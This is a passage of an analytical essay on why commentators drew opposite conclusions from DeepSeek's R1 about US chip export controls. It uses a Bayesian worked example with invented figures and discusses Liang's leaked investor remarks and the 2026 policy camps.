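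Readers could easily interpret R1 through their existing beliefs because the two figures that mattered most for judging export controls, DeepSeek's training cost and its total number of chips, were unverified. Villasenor and Amodei each acknowledged uncertainty but later drew firmer conclusions than their evidence allowed. Villasenor made his argument conditional on the cost figure, writing "If DeepSeek's claims regarding training costs prove to be accurate", and noted that the suggestion of extra computing power was "as yet unsubstantiated". A few paragraphs later he dropped the condition and wrote that Chinese companies were creating efficient methods "as a direct result" of the controls. Amodei accepted the cost figure and warned that nobody could be certain of the report of 50,000 chips. Later in the essay, he wrote that the reported mixture of chips "shows that the export controls are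 actually working".

Amodei's choice of topics also helped his argument. He played down R1 as a replication of o1 and did not mention R1-Zero, the best evidence that DeepSeek had done something new with reasoning models. But he was writing about whether China can get chips, which has little to do with R1-Zero, so he may have left it out as irrelevant.

### How careful people can move apart

Bias is not the only explanation, because two people who reason perfectly can still draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, as Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in 2014. If two people agree on how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true, and how likely if it were false, both must shift their beliefs in the same direction. But if the likelihood of the evidence also depends on some other fact, and they disagree about that fact, their beliefs can shift in opposite directions.

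For R1, the other fact could be how many chips DeepSeek had stockpiled before the rules stopped their sale. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that a model like R1, trained on second-best chips at low cost, has these chances of appearing:

- 0.5 if the controls work and DeepSeek had a large stock. It has enough chips to build the model and a strong reason to use them efficiently.
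- 0.1 if the controls work and it had no such stock.
- 0.4 if the controls do not work, whatever the stock. DeepSeek could buy what it needed, but would have less reason to economise.

Anna thinks there is a 90% chance that DeepSeek had a large stock and a 70% chance that the controls work. Ben's figures are 10% and 30%. For Anna, the chance of seeing R1 if the controls work is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46

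This is slightly higher than 0.4, the chance if they do not work, so R1 counts mildly in favour of the controls. By Bayes' rule, her new probability that they work is

(0.7 × 0.46) ÷ (0.7 × 0.46 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.73

For Ben, the chance of seeing R1 if the controls work is only 0.14, so the same release counts strongly against them.

| Probability that the controls work | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
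| Before the release | 70% | 30% |
| After the release | 73% | 13% |
| After also learning that the stock was large | 74% | 35% |
| After learning instead that there was no stock | 37% | 10% |

The release widens the gap between them from 40 points to 60, although neither has made a mistake and they agree about all three chances. The gap widens because they disagree about how likely a large stock is, not because they started with different opinions of the controls. If they had agreed about the stock, R1 would have moved both in the same direction. With these numbers, anyone who puts the chance of a large stock above 75% should take R1 as evidence that the controls work, and anyone who puts it lower should take R1 as evidence that they do not.

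Learning the truth about the stock moves Anna and Ben in the same direction. If the stock was large, Anna goes from 73% to 74% and Ben from 13% to 35%. If there was none, Anna falls to 37% and Ben to 10%. They still disagree because they started with different opinions of the controls, but the new fact no longer pushes them apart.

Some of the real disagreement depended on how much computing power people thought DeepSeek had. RAND suggested that DeepSeek's efficiency may have come from the computing power it had before the export controls. Amodei also based his argument on DeepSeek having a large number of chips. Villasenor doubted that DeepSeek had more computing power than it disclosed, so he had less reason to explain R1 that way.

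People also disagreed about when powerful AI would arrive. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* (2025), a summary from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), treated this as the most important question about the controls. A longer ICLE paper added the question of how many chips China will be able to make by then. Two people who agreed about what R1 showed could still disagree about the policy if one expected powerful AI to arrive much later.

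These differences make the January 2025 arguments look more reasonable, but they don't justify all of the confidence. Anna, who roughly shares the beliefs of a supporter of the controls, should have moved by only three points. Amodei's claim that the controls were "even more existentially important" is consistent with that small shift if he meant the stakes, because a working policy is more valuable against a stronger rival. His claim that the chip mixture "shows" the controls working is harder to defend, because leaky controls could also produce a mixture of old, legal and smuggled chips.

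How people respond when a disputed fact comes out would distinguish the two explanations. Careful reasoners should shift their views in the same direction, as Anna and Ben do, while biased ones would find a new reason to keep the views they had. The public has never had a reliable count of DeepSeek's chips, so that test has not taken place. The leaked minutes of Liang's meeting with investors came closest.

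### Two readings of Liang's leaked remarks

Soon after the minutes leaked, Li and Wen (2026) reported in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, an article for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, that institutional investors in DeepSeek said the content was genuine. Liang had spoken for about two and a half hours and answered questions for another hour. People could therefore all read the same long text, much as they could with DeepSeek's papers on V3 and R1.

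Accounts of the leaked DeepSeek transcript emphasised different parts of it. Trivium China, a consultancy that tracks Chinese policy, wrote in *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026) that compute was the only thing keeping China's best laboratories from catching up. The Taiwanese news site TechNews began its headline with Liang's view that Huawei would let China do without Nvidia within a year, and put the compute gap second. Phoenix's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a collection of quotations on a Chinese news site, began with the company's lack of targets and its goodwill towards the world. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* focused on Liang's belief that machines able to keep learning will lead to general intelligence.

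The first two readings match the two sides of the argument about export controls. If compute explains China's lag, the controls seem to be working, and if Huawei can soon replace Nvidia, they seem to be creating the rival that critics warned about. Liang made both claims, which are compatible because a company can be short of chips now and expect a domestic supplier to fix the shortage later.

Liang's count of DeepSeek's own chips was the part most useful for testing people's views, and it fits neither side well. If it is right, DeepSeek had a smaller stock in January 2025 than either Amodei or Patel and colleagues believed. In the example, a smaller stock should make both Anna and Ben less confident in the controls. But Liang's complaint about the shortage is direct evidence that Chinese laboratories can't get the chips they want, which should make both more confident. Anyone who quoted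 only the count or only the complaint could use it to support an opinion they already held.

The minutes also bear on the argument among investors. According to Li and Wen, Liang said that DeepSeek's prices were already so low that cutting them further would attract little extra use. That counts against Nadella's prediction of January 2025, at least for DeepSeek's own customers, and it comes from the company whose cheap models had prompted the prediction.

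DeepSeek apparently considered the publicity harmful. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* that the company suspended its second funding round after posts about Liang's remarks spread.

### The two camps in December 2026

Commentators were still repeating both readings of R1 itself in 2026, with much the same arguments they could have made in February 2025. In April, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepted that the controls limited Chinese companies' compute but pointed out that they had not stopped DeepSeek. It compared R1 to the Mate 60 Pro, a phone that Huawei released in 2023 despite American restrictions on 5G technology. In June, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told a Senate committee that export controls were important for preserving America's technological,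 economic and military advantages.

Companies also continued to take positions that matched their interests. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir were among the backers of a letter against broad restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). The letter warned that they could reduce competition and leave businesses more dependent on companies that sell closed models. Free models suit several of the signatories, because customers still need chips, servers or cloud computing to run them, though this doesn't make the warning wrong.

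In its note of 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group attributed the split between the two American camps to different forecasts about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many others who favour strict controls expect AI systems that build their successors without human help to give the leading country a decisive advantage, and think the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute. They also think this technology may be dangerous enough to need limits on the speed of its development, which America could accept only if China slowed down too. Huang and his allies expect self-improvement to speed up progress only gradually, as another step in normal development. In their view, tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance and waste the chance to keep it dependent on American chips.

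So far this is the situation Jern, Chang and Kemp described, in which people who disagree about one important fact can reasonably draw opposite lessons from the same events. But Rhodium also wrote that each side, including Beijing, was "discounting the costs of their preferred path" while doing more of whatever fitted its worldview, which is closer to biased assimilation.

Both camps had another event to interpret in November 2026, when Huang resigned in a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, the Singapore chip-rental company. According to Mueller, he was back as chief executive 11 days later. Lawmakers who wanted tighter controls took the affair as evidence of how many chips were reaching China. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, presented Huang's departure as a victory for Anthropic's allies. Mueller objected that the scandal had drawn attention away from whether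 the controls were wise.

Global Times, a newspaper owned by People's Daily, saw little difference between the camps. Its editorial said Huang's views, like those of the lawmakers questioning him, remained "trapped in a zero-sum mindset", because he too wanted the United States to get the best chips first and in the largest numbers. It added that whatever Washington decided would not affect China's accelerating technological advance. But Liang had told his investors in May that a lack of compute explained nearly all of China's lag.
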